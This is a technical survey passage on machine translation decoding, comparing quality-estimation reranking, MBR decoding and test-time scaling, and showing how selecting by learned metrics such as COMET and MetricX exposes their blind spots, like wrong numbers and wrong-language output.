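The two reranked outputs scored above the human translation on both QE metrics, but raters placed them below ordinary beam search. Checking one version of COMET-QE against the other would therefore not have revealed the problem. BLEU fell sharply for the reranked outputs, but it also fell for the MBR output, which raters liked best.

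Some of the reranked translations contained serious errors or had nothing to do with the source. Freitag and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because plain sampling produces some very bad candidates. MBR decoding penalises such a candidate for differing from the rest, while reranking rejects it only if the QE metric gives it a low score. The experiment did not test whether a pool with fewer bad candidates would have prevented the failure.

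### Four rankers on cleaner pools

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* provides evidence on that point, because its main comparisons used no plain samples. The study covered four datasets. For English–German and English–Russian news it used large models that had won the WMT competition in 2019, with nucleus samples as candidates. For English–German and English–French talks it used small models trained on little more than 200,000 sentence pairs, with candidates from beam search. Four rankers then chose among the candidates:

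- single-metric reranking with one of four QE metrics, among them COMET-QE
- tuned reranking with all four QE metrics and the model's log-probability
- MBR decoding with BLEU, BLEURT or COMET as the utility metric
- tuned reranking to shorten the list, followed by MBR decoding among the candidates that remained

The rerankers chose from 200 candidates, while MBR decoding chose from only 50. Tuned reranking of 100 candidates took about as long as MBR decoding with 50, so the tuned reranker had roughly twice as much ranking time in this comparison.

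Reranking with a single metric had mixed effects on the automatic scores. With the large English–German model, choosing by COMET-QE raised COMET from 0.580 to 0.601 but cut BLEU from 36.0 to 29.8. Choosing by OpenKiwi, a QE metric trained to predict MQM scores, lowered both. Tuned reranking with COMET as its target reached 0.628 on COMET and lost less than two BLEU points. With the small English–German model, tuned reranking improved every automatic metric, including BLEU. The two-stage method had the highest COMET score on all four datasets when COMET was also its utility metric.

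A drop in BLEU could mean the translations were worse or only that their wording was less predictable, so the researchers ran two human studies. In the first, professional translators rated 300 sentences per dataset, none longer than 30 words. They saw each sentence's translations side by side in random order and scored them from 1 (no overlap in meaning with the source) to 5 (equal in meaning and natural). An asterisk marks a significant improvement over beam search.

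| Output | English–German, large | English–Russian, large | English–German, small | English–French, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 4.51 | 4.07 | 4.38 | 4.00 |
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| COMET-QE alone | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Tuned reranking | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90* | 4.05* |
| MBR with COMET | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79* | 4.05* |
| Tuned reranking, then MBR | 4.30 | 3.72* | 3.83* | 4.09* |

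Single-metric reranking never beat beam search, although it raised the COMET score on every dataset. A better pool of candidates was evidently not enough to make COMET-QE reliable on its own. The other three methods clearly helped the small models. With the large models, most differences could have been due to chance.

In the second study, professional linguists marked errors under MQM in the output of the large models. Minor, major and critical errors counted 1, 5 and 10 points. Higher scores are better, unlike in the scoring used by Freitag and colleagues.

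| Output | COMET, English–Russian | MQM, English–Russian | COMET, English–German | MQM, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | – | 99.3 | – | 97.0 |
| Beam search | 0.536 | 79.8 | 0.580 | 95.7 |
| COMET-QE alone | 0.621 | 76.3 | 0.601 | 93.5 |
| Tuned reranking | 0.644 | 86.0* | 0.628 | 96.2 |
| MBR with COMET | 0.624 | 83.7 | 0.636 | 94.4 |
| Tuned reranking, then MBR | 0.674 | 86.8* | 0.642 | 95.4 |

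In Russian, single-metric reranking and MBR decoding had almost the same COMET score, but their MQM scores differed by more than seven points. Choosing by COMET-QE alone increased critical errors from 49 to 80, while the other methods reduced them slightly, to between 40 and 45. The two best methods also made about half as many word-choice errors as beam search.

The German results were much closer together. Only tuned reranking scored above beam search, by half a point, and the difference was not significant. MBR decoding and the two-stage method scored slightly below beam search despite having the highest COMET scores. The two methods that used tuned reranking made fewer formality mistakes, such as using the wrong pronoun, but more mistakes in word choice. The paper's general conclusion that these methods consistently beat beam search fits the small models and the Russian output better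 than it fits the large German model.

Unlike single-metric reranking, tuned reranking uses several metrics, includes the model's log-probability, and sets the weights using human references. Any of these differences could explain its advantage, but the study did not test them separately.

### Translation models that learn quality labels

Using a separate QE metric means running a second large network for every translation. In *Quality-Aware Translation Models*, Tomani, Vilar and colleagues (2023) instead trained the translation model on quality scores. They scored 296 million English–German training pairs with MetricX-QE, divided them into ten equal groups by score and gave each pair a label from 0 (worst) to 9 (best). They tried two ways of using the labels.

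Quality-aware prompting appends a quality label to each source sentence during training. The model learns how translations differ by label, and the system always adds label 9 when translating new text. For "Needless to say, it was chaos", label 0 produced a German sentence about a very nice day, label 5 produced "Es war ein Chaos", which omits "Needless to say", and label 9 produced a nearly perfect translation.

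In quality-aware prediction, the quality label comes at the end of the translation, so the model learns to predict the quality of its own output. The system draws 1,024 samples, sorts them by predicted label and breaks ties by the probability the model assigned to that label.

Human raters scored the output using MQM, and lower scores here mean better translations. All the models in the table used the full training data.

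| Method | Candidates | COMET | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | – | 85.8 | 1.81 |
| Reranking with MetricX-QE | 1,024 | 86.9 | 1.50 |
| Quality-aware prompting | – | 87.1 | 1.43 |
| Quality-aware prediction | 1,024 | 86.5 | 2.07 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 50 | 86.8 | 1.41 |
| Quality-aware prompting and MBR | 50 | 87.4 | 1.36 |

In this study, unlike the two earlier ones, reranking with a single external metric significantly reduced the error score. The use of a newer metric, MetricX-QE instead of COMET-QE, may have helped, as may the use of epsilon samples as candidates. Single-metric reranking can improve translations, but its success depends on the metric and the candidate pool.

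Reranking by predicted scores raised COMET but produced more translation errors than ordinary decoding. The model was less accurate than the metric that had supplied its labels. In a separate test on individual segments, its scores had a correlation of 0.41 with human scores, compared with 0.63 for MetricX-QE. When a less accurate model scores 1,024 candidates, there are many chances for it to give the top score to a seriously flawed translation.

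Prompting did slightly better than external reranking, and it did not require generating a pool of candidates. Much of its benefit may come from separating good training data from bad. When Tomani and colleagues discarded the lower-scoring half of the training data, ordinary decoding reached 87.0 on COMET, and adding quality labels raised this only to 87.3. Human raters did not assess the models trained on the filtered data.

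### Scoring partial translations

Reranking also cannot remove an early mistake that every candidate contains. *Quality-Aware Decoding* (Koneru, Huck and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a paragraph that begins with "Department of Homeland Security". The correct German begins "Ministerium für Innere Sicherheit", but all 25 translations kept by beam search started with an error. The model had divided its probability between two correct ways to continue, "Inn" and "Inner", so the incorrect lower-case "inn" was more probable than either. Several good continuations can all get high quality scores, but they must share probability because next-token probabilities add up to one.

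Using QE during generation requires a metric that can score unfinished sentences. Most learned metrics were trained only on complete translations and might penalise a good beginning for being incomplete. Koneru and colleagues adapted Tower, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, to label each token as good or bad based on the source and the preceding text. They trained it on WMT translations in which MQM annotators had marked the errors.

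The annotations do not show where within a marked passage the error begins. For example, if a translation has "played" instead of "play", the first four letters are correct. The team therefore labelled only the last token of each marked passage as bad and excluded the passage's other tokens from training. The quality score of a partial translation is the average log-probability that its tokens are good.

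Decoding then works like beam search with an additional step. For each of five partial translations, the system takes the five most probable next tokens and scores the 25 results with

α · (average log-probability of the tokens) + (1 − α) · (quality score)

The weight α sets the balance between the two models. The best five continue to the next step.

On English–German paragraphs, the method raised XCOMET, a newer metric of the COMET family, from 86.9 with beam search to 89.0. Reranking 25 finished translations with a QE version of XCOMET reached 87.8. The advantage over reranking was 1.16 points on paragraphs but 0.38 when the team translated the same text sentence by sentence. This would be consistent with the search tending to discard good candidates for long texts early. On single sentences from Chinese to English, the advantage was 0.33.

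The token-level model roughly doubles the decoding time. It was also slightly less accurate than the best complete-sentence metric in the comparison, with a correlation of 0.41 against 0.44. Koneru and colleagues did not use human raters. MetricX scores also improved, so it is less likely that the method merely suited XCOMET, but both metrics may miss the same errors.

### Reranking whole documents

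Reranking still helps with longer texts, though less. Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation*, using paragraphs and documents that three systems translated between English and Japanese. The best learned metric scores a document in windows of seven sentences and averages the results. Using it to choose between two candidates raised BLEURT by 2.0 points, and choosing among 32 raised it by 5.1. For the longest documents, of 512 to 1,024 tokens, the gain with 32 candidates was only 2.3 points. COMETKiwi and several other metrics in the study accept at most 512 tokens, so they may leave the end of a long document unscored.

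Which reranker scored best depended on the evaluator. COMETKiwi and its variants generally led when BLEURT or COMET-22 scored the output. When GPT-4.1-mini scored it from 0 to 100, the leader was a reranker that used the same type of prompt with a different language model. Mrozinski and colleagues warn that evaluators may be biased towards rerankers that use related methods, and they had no human ratings to check this.

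One reranker that had a language model list the errors in each candidate, then chose the candidate with the lowest weighted total, became worse as the pool grew. For one translation system, the COMET-22 score rose from 72.6 to 72.9 with two candidates, then fell to 71.3 with 32. Mrozinski and colleagues point to two weaknesses in the scoring. A nonsensical translation may receive a single major error, while a flawed but understandable one gives the model several errors to list. A candidate also gets a perfect score if the model fails to produce a list. A larger pool contains more candidates that can benefit from these faults. Adding a very heavily weighted category for critical errors reduced the decline but did not stop it.

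### Reranking as test-time scaling

Test-time scaling means using more computation during translation, here by generating more candidates, instead of using a larger model. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, measured its effects with Qwen2.5, a 2024 family of language models, in five sizes from 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used the models without additional training and increased the number of candidates, N, in powers of two from 1 to 1,024. They chose among the candidates using COMETKiwi-22, the metric that did no better than the candidate-only control in the 2025 WMT evaluation. The tests covered six language pairs with plentiful data and one, English–Icelandic, with little.

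For English–Japanese, four bilingual annotators scored 50 segments per system under ESA.

| Model size | One candidate | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

The human translation scored 73.5. Every model improved, and the 14-billion-parameter model with 1,024 candidates scored slightly above the 72-billion-parameter model with one. The smallest model still scored below the two largest. The test used only 50 segments, so small differences mean little. With a single candidate, the 7-billion-parameter model scored below the 3-billion-parameter model, which suggests considerable noise.

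Starting from a single nucleus sample (p = 0.95) also makes the gains look large, because such a sample is usually worse than the greedy or beam search output that systems normally return. The study did not measure how much of the gain would remain over greedy or beam search.

Averaged over the six language pairs, scores on neural metrics kept rising up to 1,024 candidates, while BLEU and chrF++, a variant of chrF, peaked at 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly. The English–Chinese results include scores from Remedy, a learned metric that Tan had helped develop.

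| Model size | Candidates | BLEU | Remedy | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1 | 30.4 | 62.6 | 70.9 |
| 3 billion | 8 | 31.7 | 65.3 | 74.7 |
| 3 billion | 1,024 | 31.7 | 65.8 | 77.7 |
| 72 billion | 1 | 40.6 | 67.3 | 77.3 |
| 72 billion | 8 | 40.9 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| 72 billion | 1,024 | 40.6 | 68.0 | 80.9 |

Most of the gain on Remedy came from the first eight candidates. XCOMET scores kept rising well beyond eight, but XCOMET belongs to the same family as COMETKiwi, so its later gains are weaker evidence of better translation. The annotators rated only the two ends of the range, so their ratings cannot show where real improvement stopped.

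Tan and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations per source text as

2G · (P + N · T) + 2Q · N · S

G is the number of parameters in the translation model, and Q is the number in the QE metric. P is the length of the prompt, T the average length of a translation and S the combined length of the source and a candidate, all in tokens. The translation model processes the prompt once but generates N translations. COMETKiwi has only about half a billion parameters, so generating the candidates takes far more compute than scoring them.

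For the same computation, a larger model usually gave better results than a smaller one with many candidates. The 14-billion-parameter model was an exception. With about eight candidates, it matched or slightly exceeded a single output of the 72-billion-parameter model on several neural metrics, using slightly less computation and about 28 gigabytes of memory instead of more than 100. Its English–Chinese BLEU score was still lower, at 38.0 against 40.6.

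For English–Icelandic, reranking more candidates made the translations worse. BLEU and chrF++ fell substantially for every model except the largest, because the smaller models often mixed other languages into the Icelandic and COMETKiwi did not penalise this. In one example, about the oversight of prisons, the output with only one candidate was garbled Icelandic with a COMETKiwi score of 0.30. The output chosen from 1,024 candidates was almost entirely in Chinese and scored 0.80. Scores from other neural metrics also rose steadily with the number of candidates, even though those metrics compared the output with a human translation in Icelandic.

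## Metric errors that decoding brings to light

Reranking revealed that COMETKiwi does not sufficiently penalize Chinese text in an Icelandic translation, although nobody had designed a test for that fault. Decoding with a metric can therefore also test the metric. Ordinary metric evaluations mostly use translations from carefully built systems, so errors that these systems seldom make hardly affect the results. The training data for learned metrics also contains few such errors.

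Decoding selects the candidate that the metric scores highest from a varied pool. If the metric penalizes a type of error too lightly, candidates containing it are selected too often, and the error becomes more common in the output than under other decoding methods. A larger pool contains more of these candidates, a risk that *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) also points out. Decoding can only reveal errors that the translation model produces, and someone still has to read the output to notice them.

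### Length and word frequency

Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, ran MBR decoding with versions of three lexical metrics, BLEU, chrF and METEOR, and up to 100 samples per sentence. The metrics differ in how they balance precision, the share of the candidate's text that also occurs in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference that also occurs in the candidate. A short, safe candidate tends to have high precision, while a long one has a better chance of high recall. Of the chrF versions, chrF-0.5 gives more weight to precision and chrF-2 gives more to recall.

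The table shows the average length of the translations in tokens.

| Output | Danish–Esperanto | Azerbaijani–English | Belarusian–Russian | German–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 11.91 | 15.54 | 8.41 | 20.19 |
| Single sample | 11.73 | 15.15 | 8.29 | 19.99 |
| Beam search, adjusted for length | 11.61 | 14.45 | 8.23 | 19.62 |
| MBR with BLEU | 11.51 | 14.41 | 8.18 | 19.55 |
| MBR with chrF-0.5 | 10.63 | 12.99 | 8.08 | 18.02 |
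| MBR with chrF-2 | 12.50 | 15.88 | 8.31 | 20.89 |

Single samples were close in length to the human translations, so the translation models were not the main cause of the length differences. Changing only the balance between precision and recall in chrF changed the average length of German–French translations by almost three tokens. Müller and Sennrich also tried to remove the bias by scoring each pair in both directions and combining the two scores, but the resulting translations were still shorter than the human ones.

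MBR decoding also overused common words, though less than beam search did. A rare word appears in few samples, so a candidate containing it overlaps less with the pseudo-references and scores lower on a lexical metric.

In the same experiments, MBR decoding removed errors that the metrics penalise heavily. When about 10% of the training examples were untranslated copies of the source, around half of the beam search outputs were copies, but fewer than 10% of the MBR outputs were. MBR rarely selected copies because they bore little resemblance to the other samples.

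### The wrong year

The biases of lexical metrics were largely known before anyone decoded with them, but those of learned metrics are harder to predict. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used decoding to find weaknesses in COMET. They trained one translation model from German to English and another from English to German, and drew 100 plain samples for each of about 1,000 news sentences per direction. The samples served as both candidates and pseudo-references. The utility metrics were BLEU, chrF++ and two versions of COMET, one from 2020 trained on direct assessments and one from 2021 trained on MQM scores.

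The analysis began with a side-by-side reading of the outputs. One German sentence says that a musician named Green left his band in 1970, three years after it was founded. With chrF++, MBR decoding chose "Already three years after the foundation, Green left the band in 1970." With COMET, it chose "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980." The second translation reads a little better but has the wrong year. In several such cases, most of the samples had the correct number or name, so comparing translations with these pseudo-references should have penalized the error.

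To see how common this was, Amrhein and Sennrich automatically compared the numbers in each output with those in the source, and the names of people with those in a human translation. The first four columns of the table give the agreement as an F1 score, where higher is better. The last column gives the share of numbers that were wrong in the MBR outputs, combining both translation directions, after a manual check of every mismatch.

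| Output | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German | Genuine number errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 | – |
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 | – |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 | 4.4% |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 | 4.6% |
| MBR with COMET, 2020 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 | 7.2% |
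| MBR with COMET, 2021 | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 | 16.6% |

Even human translators score below 100 because the program counts "15:00" for "3 pm" as a mismatch. The manual check found a false alarm rate of about 3% whichever metric had chosen the output, so false alarms do not explain the differences. The evidence on names is weaker because nobody checked those mismatches by hand. From German to English, the 2020 version of COMET did no worse on names than BLEU.

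Beam search outputs kept numbers intact more often than any of the MBR outputs. Training data drawn mostly from beam search would therefore contain few wrong numbers, which may be why COMET had not learned to penalise them.

### How much a wrong digit costs

An earlier WMT test had given COMET a better report. Shown a correct translation and one with swapped numbers, it mostly preferred the correct one. But candidates in a real pool differ in many ways at once, so it also matters how much a wrong number costs compared with other flaws. Amrhein and Sennrich measured this with what they call an MBR-based sensitivity analysis:

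1. Score a human translation against the 100 samples for that sentence, as in ordinary MBR decoding.
2. Make one change to the translation. Add, delete or replace a digit in a number, or a letter in a name or an ordinary noun, or swap the whole number, name or noun for another.
3. Score the changed translation against the same 100 samples.
4. Subtract the first score from the second, and average the difference over all sentences.

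Because the pseudo-references stay the same, the difference in score comes from the change alone. With the 2020 version of COMET, the average difference was -0.037 for numbers, -0.068 for names and -0.232 for nouns. COMET therefore penalised noun errors about six times as much as number errors, even though a misspelt noun usually remains understandable and a changed digit gives the reader a false fact. Replacing a single digit, such as changing 1970 to 1980, lowered the score least, by 0.024 from German to English and 0.011 from English to German.

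COMET did notice gross failures. Replacing the translation with an unrelated sentence lowered the score by 1.3 to 1.6.

The average absolute difference in score between two human translations of the same sentence was 0.111, three times the drop caused by a wrong number. Slightly better wording can therefore outweigh a wrong year, which fits the example of the band.

Changing a number or name lowered BLEU more than changing a noun did. Changing a name also lowered chrF++ more than changing a noun did, but changing a number had about the same effect as changing a noun.

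### A fault in the metric or an effect of the method

COMET's low penalties for wrong numbers might be due to weak pseudo-references. If the samples already differ from the candidate in many places, one more difference might have little effect on the score. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore repeated the analysis with two human translations in place of the samples, this time making the changes to beam search outputs.

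| Change | Against 100 samples | Against two human translations |
|---|---|---|
| Number | -0.037 | -0.068 |
| Name | -0.068 | -0.123 |
| Noun | -0.232 | -0.360 |

All the penalties grew, so weak pseudo-references do make COMET less sensitive. But even with the kind of reference COMET was built for, a wrong number still lowered the score less than a fifth as much as a changed noun. COMET can therefore also miss wrong numbers when researchers use it to compare finished systems.

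A second check suggests that the two versions of COMET failed for partly different reasons. Amrhein and Sennrich used each metric to pick the sample closest to the two human translations, which is impossible in practice but removes the effect of weak pseudo-references. Number agreement rose by about nine points in both directions with the 2021 version, to 91.4 and 86.0, but changed by less than half a point with the 2020 version. Much of the 2021 version's 16.6% error rate therefore seems to come from using samples as references, while the 2020 version's smaller error rate reflects the metric itself. From English to German, both versions still scored well below chrF++, which reached 93.6.

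### Retraining COMET on invented errors

If COMET is insensitive to wrong numbers because its training data contains too few of them, adding more examples should help. To test this, Amrhein and Sennrich took system outputs from the 2017 to 2019 WMT evaluations that contained a number or a name, and introduced the same kinds of errors, except that they did not change nouns or swap whole names for others. They scored each altered translation at the original's human score minus a fixed penalty. They then added these roughly 61,000 examples to about 640,000 originals and trained three new versions of the 2020 metric, using a different penalty for each.

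| Penalty in training | Number | Name | Noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original metric) | -0.037 | -0.068 | -0.232 |
| 0.2 | -0.047 | -0.069 | -0.219 |
| 0.5 | -0.219 | -0.198 | -0.279 |
| 0.8 | -0.393 | -0.343 | -0.337 |

With the largest penalty, an error in a number lowered the score more than an error in a noun, and about ten times as much as before. Replacing a whole name with another also lowered the score more than before, although training had not included such replacements. But replacing a single digit still lowered the score less than replacing a letter in a noun, by 0.305 compared with 0.394 from German to English.

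Retraining the metric had a smaller effect on actual translations. For German to English, number agreement in the MBR output rose from 90.3 to 92.7 and name agreement from 65.3 to 66.5. For English to German, number agreement rose from 89.1 to 90.2 and name agreement from 54.2 to 60.5. The retrained metric never beat both BLEU and chrF++ in these four comparisons, and beam search remained ahead in all of them.

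When invented errors made up more than 10% of the training data, the gap between nouns and the other two categories began to widen again, probably because the data contained fewer intact numbers for contrast. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the underlying language model represents different numbers, and different rare names, in much the same way, and that this may be hard to undo with later training. They did not test this explanation.

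Although the penalty for a wrong number grew tenfold after retraining, the metric's average correlation with human rankings of translation systems changed by no more than 0.006. The standard evaluation of the time could therefore hardly detect this fault and could not have guided its repair.

The study covers one language pair, one family of metrics and a modest translation model trained on 5.6 million sentence pairs. A stronger model would produce fewer wrong numbers, so the error rates do not apply to today's systems. The sensitivity analysis with human references depends less on the model. Amrhein and Sennrich also noticed reversed negations and meaningless German compounds in the COMET output but did not count them. No independent raters judged whether the translations were better or worse overall.

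### What selection and training have exposed in newer metrics

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo et al., 2026) describes the clearest recent case, which arose by accident during work to create substitute references for WMT 2026 in languages without human translations. Seven models translated 3,277 documents with various prompts, giving up to 26 candidates per document. The first selector ranked the candidates by MetricX-24 and by CometKiwi-XL, a larger relative of COMETKiwi-22, and kept the one with the best average rank.

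The team ran a language identifier on the winning translations, and it flagged 154 documents as being in the wrong language. Nine of these were correct Indonesian that the program had mistaken for Malay. Most of the other 145 were fluent texts in a larger neighbouring language. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. Of the 198 meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian.

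Choosing the candidate most similar to the other top-ranked candidates, as in MBR decoding, did not solve the problem. Kanojia and colleagues compared the top three with one another using a reference-based COMET metric and still got 87 flagged documents. Candidates in the same wrong language raise each other's scores, just as repeated copies of an error do.

The metrics did not strongly prefer the wrong language. In a later selector that used MetricX-24 and a language check, turning off the check brought back 162 flagged documents but improved the average MetricX score by only 0.05 on a 25-point scale. Selection can pick a translation with an error that the metric barely penalises, because a small advantage elsewhere is enough to outweigh the penalty.

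Training with a metric can also expose its faults. In reinforcement learning, a translation model produces several outputs, a metric scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. In *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), models trained with reference-free metrics as the only reward learned to repeat the source sentence in some language directions.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the faults with an English sentence about safety in gymnastics, to be translated into Chinese. MetricX-24, which scores from -25 to 0 (perfect), gave -2.36 to a Korean translation and -2.05 to a Chinese one with an invented clause about athletes training without worry. A Chinese translation without these faults scored lower, at -2.91, but it is a poor comparison because it misnamed the organisation and repeated the whole text. XCOMET also scored the Korean translation highly,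 at 97.9 out of 100, but gave only 81.1 to the one with the invented clause.

### Hand-built tests of newer metrics

With a challenge set, developers instead choose which errors to test, write examples of them and see how each metric responds. In *Remedy-R*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) ran several metrics on one such set, to which they added 50 unrelated sentences. Every translation in the table below is useless to the intended reader and should get a very low score. GEMBA-ESA prompts GPT-4 to judge translations. MetricX-24 scores again range from -25 to 0, and the others from 0 to 100.

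| Metric | Empty output | Copy of the source | Wrong language | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 57.0 | 69.9 | 67.8 | 45.2 |
| COMETKiwi | 54.9 | 52.2 | 82.6 | 42.0 |
| XCOMET | 73.8 | 82.0 | 85.7 | 20.3 |
| MetricX-24, with reference | -9.6 | -12.6 | -3.1 | -24.2 |
| MetricX-24, no reference | -7.3 | -11.4 | -2.5 | -24.3 |
| GEMBA-ESA | 14.0 | 11.1 | 14.3 | 1.3 |

MetricX-24 reliably detected unrelated text but deducted only about three points for the wrong language, less than the five that MQM assigns to one major error. Its low scores for copied sources seem to conflict with Liu and colleagues' experiments, in which models learned to copy. The fault may depend on the language or the text, and an average over a small test set can hide such variation.

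A high score on a challenge set does not prove that decoding would choose that output. COMET-22 often scores competent translations above 80, so an empty output at 57 would lose to most candidates. A wrong-language output at 82.6 could win, which is consistent with selection having exposed the wrong-language fault but not the empty-output one. With MetricX-24, an empty candidate might sometimes win on difficult texts. In Kanojia and colleagues' data, the English–Estonian translations that people had rated best averaged -8.3, lower than the -7.3 for empty output in the table. The two figures come from different texts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

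The language-model judge did much better on all four tests. Tan and colleagues were also promoting their own metric, a language model that writes an analysis before giving a score. Its largest version gave nearly all these outputs very low scores, but its smallest version gave copied sources an average score of 90 when it had no reference. Using a language model as a judge therefore does not by itself remove such faults.

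MetricX-25 still misjudges output in the wrong language. *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) used 18 Japanese passages to be translated into Chinese, and compared each metric's scores for an English version and a mixture of English and Chinese. MetricX-25 scored the pure English higher in 16 cases, even with a Chinese reference, and COMETKiwi-22 did so in 17. A prompted language model, mr7.2.1, scored the mixture higher every time, but it gave some empty outputs scores in the upper half of its range. MetricX-25 scored empty outputs around the middle of its range.

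Knowles and colleagues also scored translations from six early stages of a model's training, the worst of which were mostly nonsense. MetricX-25 and COMETKiwi-22 had difficulty ranking the weakest stages, which is a drawback when the pool consists of plain samples. Knowles and colleagues used only ten examples of each length in their tests of empty output, and they warn against drawing broad conclusions from their smaller experiments.

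Names are harder to assess. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) kept the candidate unchanged and introduced errors into the human reference, much like those a weak pseudo-reference might contain in MBR decoding. When they swapped a small number of names in the reference, typically one, the largest XCOMET model scored the candidate higher in 38% of segments, and MetricX-24 in 30%. These figures need caution because the two versions of the reference probably differed in other ways. The same change raised chrF by an average of 49 points, which one different name could hardly do.

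In another of their tests, a reference in a third language lowered MetricX-24 scores by only 0.8 points, compared with 7.1 for a neighbouring sentence from the same document. Kim and colleagues count the small drop as a weakness, but it may be reasonable, because the candidate had not changed and the foreign reference still had the right meaning. The tests that put the wrong language into the candidate are better evidence of a fault.

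None of these challenge sets tests altered numbers separately, so they don't show whether MetricX-25 or the newest language-model judges would still miss an error such as 1980 in place of 1970.

Comparing metric scores with human ratings can reveal faults that neither decoding nor a prepared test was meant to find. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) examines social media posts, where a literal translation often misses a cultural reference. Human raters gave error-free translations an average of 2.33 and those with severe errors 0.29, but COMETKiwi scored the severely wrong ones higher, at 0.569 compared with 0.532. Translations that XCOMET scored above 0.7 but people scored at 1 or below made up 29% of the validation data, and nearly half of these had errors related to culture. Finding a missed cultural reference requires a reader who knows both languages, whereas a language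 identifier can detect Russian in place of Kazakh.

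## Score gains that human raters do not confirm

A high score on the utility metric is weak evidence of a good translation, because decoding chose the translation for that score. Researchers therefore often decode with one metric and evaluate with another, as Vamvas and Sennrich did when they maximised COMET-22 and reported BLEURT. This works only if the two metrics make different errors. If both penalise an invented detail too lightly, a translation containing one can get the highest score on the first metric and still score well on the second. Shared errors are plausible because most learned metrics have similar architectures and are trained on similar ratings.

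### Decoding with one metric and scoring with others

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested the safeguard with many metrics. They translated with Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model from 2023, using five example translations in the prompt. They drew 128 epsilon samples for each source segment in 14 language pairs. Four pairs link English with German and Chinese in both directions, and the other ten run from English into languages such as Swahili, Hindi and Hungarian. They then chose among the samples with 12 reference-based metrics (by MBR decoding) and five QE metrics (by reranking). Finally, they scored the outputs with all the general-purpose metrics, using a human translation as the reference for those that need one.

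The table shows part of the result, averaged over the language pairs. Each row is the metric that chose the output, and each column is the metric that scored it. MetricX is a penalty, so lower is better, while higher is better in the other columns.

| Output chosen by | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | COMET-22 | BLEURT | Sentence BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 26.4 |
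| MetricX | 0.656 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 18.1 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.899 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 17.6 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 18.5 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 85.2 | 76.7 | 19.9 |
| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 79.3 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 23.2 |
| BLEURT | 1.35 | 83.8 | 78.6 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 21.0 |
| Sentence BLEU | 1.61 | 82.2 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 27.1 |

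The output selected with each metric scored best on that metric. This is true by definition for QE metrics, but it is an empirical result for reference-based metrics, because decoding used pseudo-references and the final scoring used human references.

MBR decoding with MetricX cut the MetricX penalty by more than half. It also raised XCOMET-XXL from 82.3 to 85.5, so a researcher using XCOMET-XXL as the independent check would have reported a significant improvement. But the same translations scored slightly worse than greedy translations on COMET-22 and much worse on sentence BLEU (18.1 against 26.4).

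Reranking with one metric tended to improve scores most on closely related metrics. Reranking with CometKiwi23-XXL raised scores on XCOMET-XXL, which belongs to the same family, by 4.3 points, but improved MetricX scores by only 0.15.

The drop in BLEU does not show whether quality improved either, since the MBR output that raters preferred in 2022 had also lost BLEU points. Kovacs and colleagues call the problem metric bias, the amount by which a score gain exceeds the real gain in quality when outputs were chosen using that metric or a similar one. Measuring it requires human ratings.

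### What the raters found

Professional raters used MQM to annotate translations of 400 source segments in each of six language pairs: Chinese to English, and English to German, Hausa, Swahili, Hindi and Malayalam. The same rater marked the errors in all the competing translations of a segment. Scores ran from 0 to 25, where lower is better. The comparison included MetricX and MetricX-QE for all six pairs, COMET versions specialised in African or Indian languages where they applied, and XCOMET-XXL, CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET-22 for the German and Chinese pairs only.

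Choosing with a single metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding. In four cases the raters found the chosen translations significantly worse:

- MBR decoding with MetricX, from Chinese to English
- reranking with MetricX-QE, from English to Malayalam
- reranking with AfriCOMET-QE, from English to Swahili
- MBR decoding with IndicCOMET, from English to Malayalam

Other neural metrics had scored the same translations as significantly better than those from greedy decoding. The study compared single-metric methods with greedy decoding roughly two dozen times. If none of the methods truly differed from greedy decoding, we would expect about one significant loss at most by chance, so the four observed are hard to dismiss as noise.

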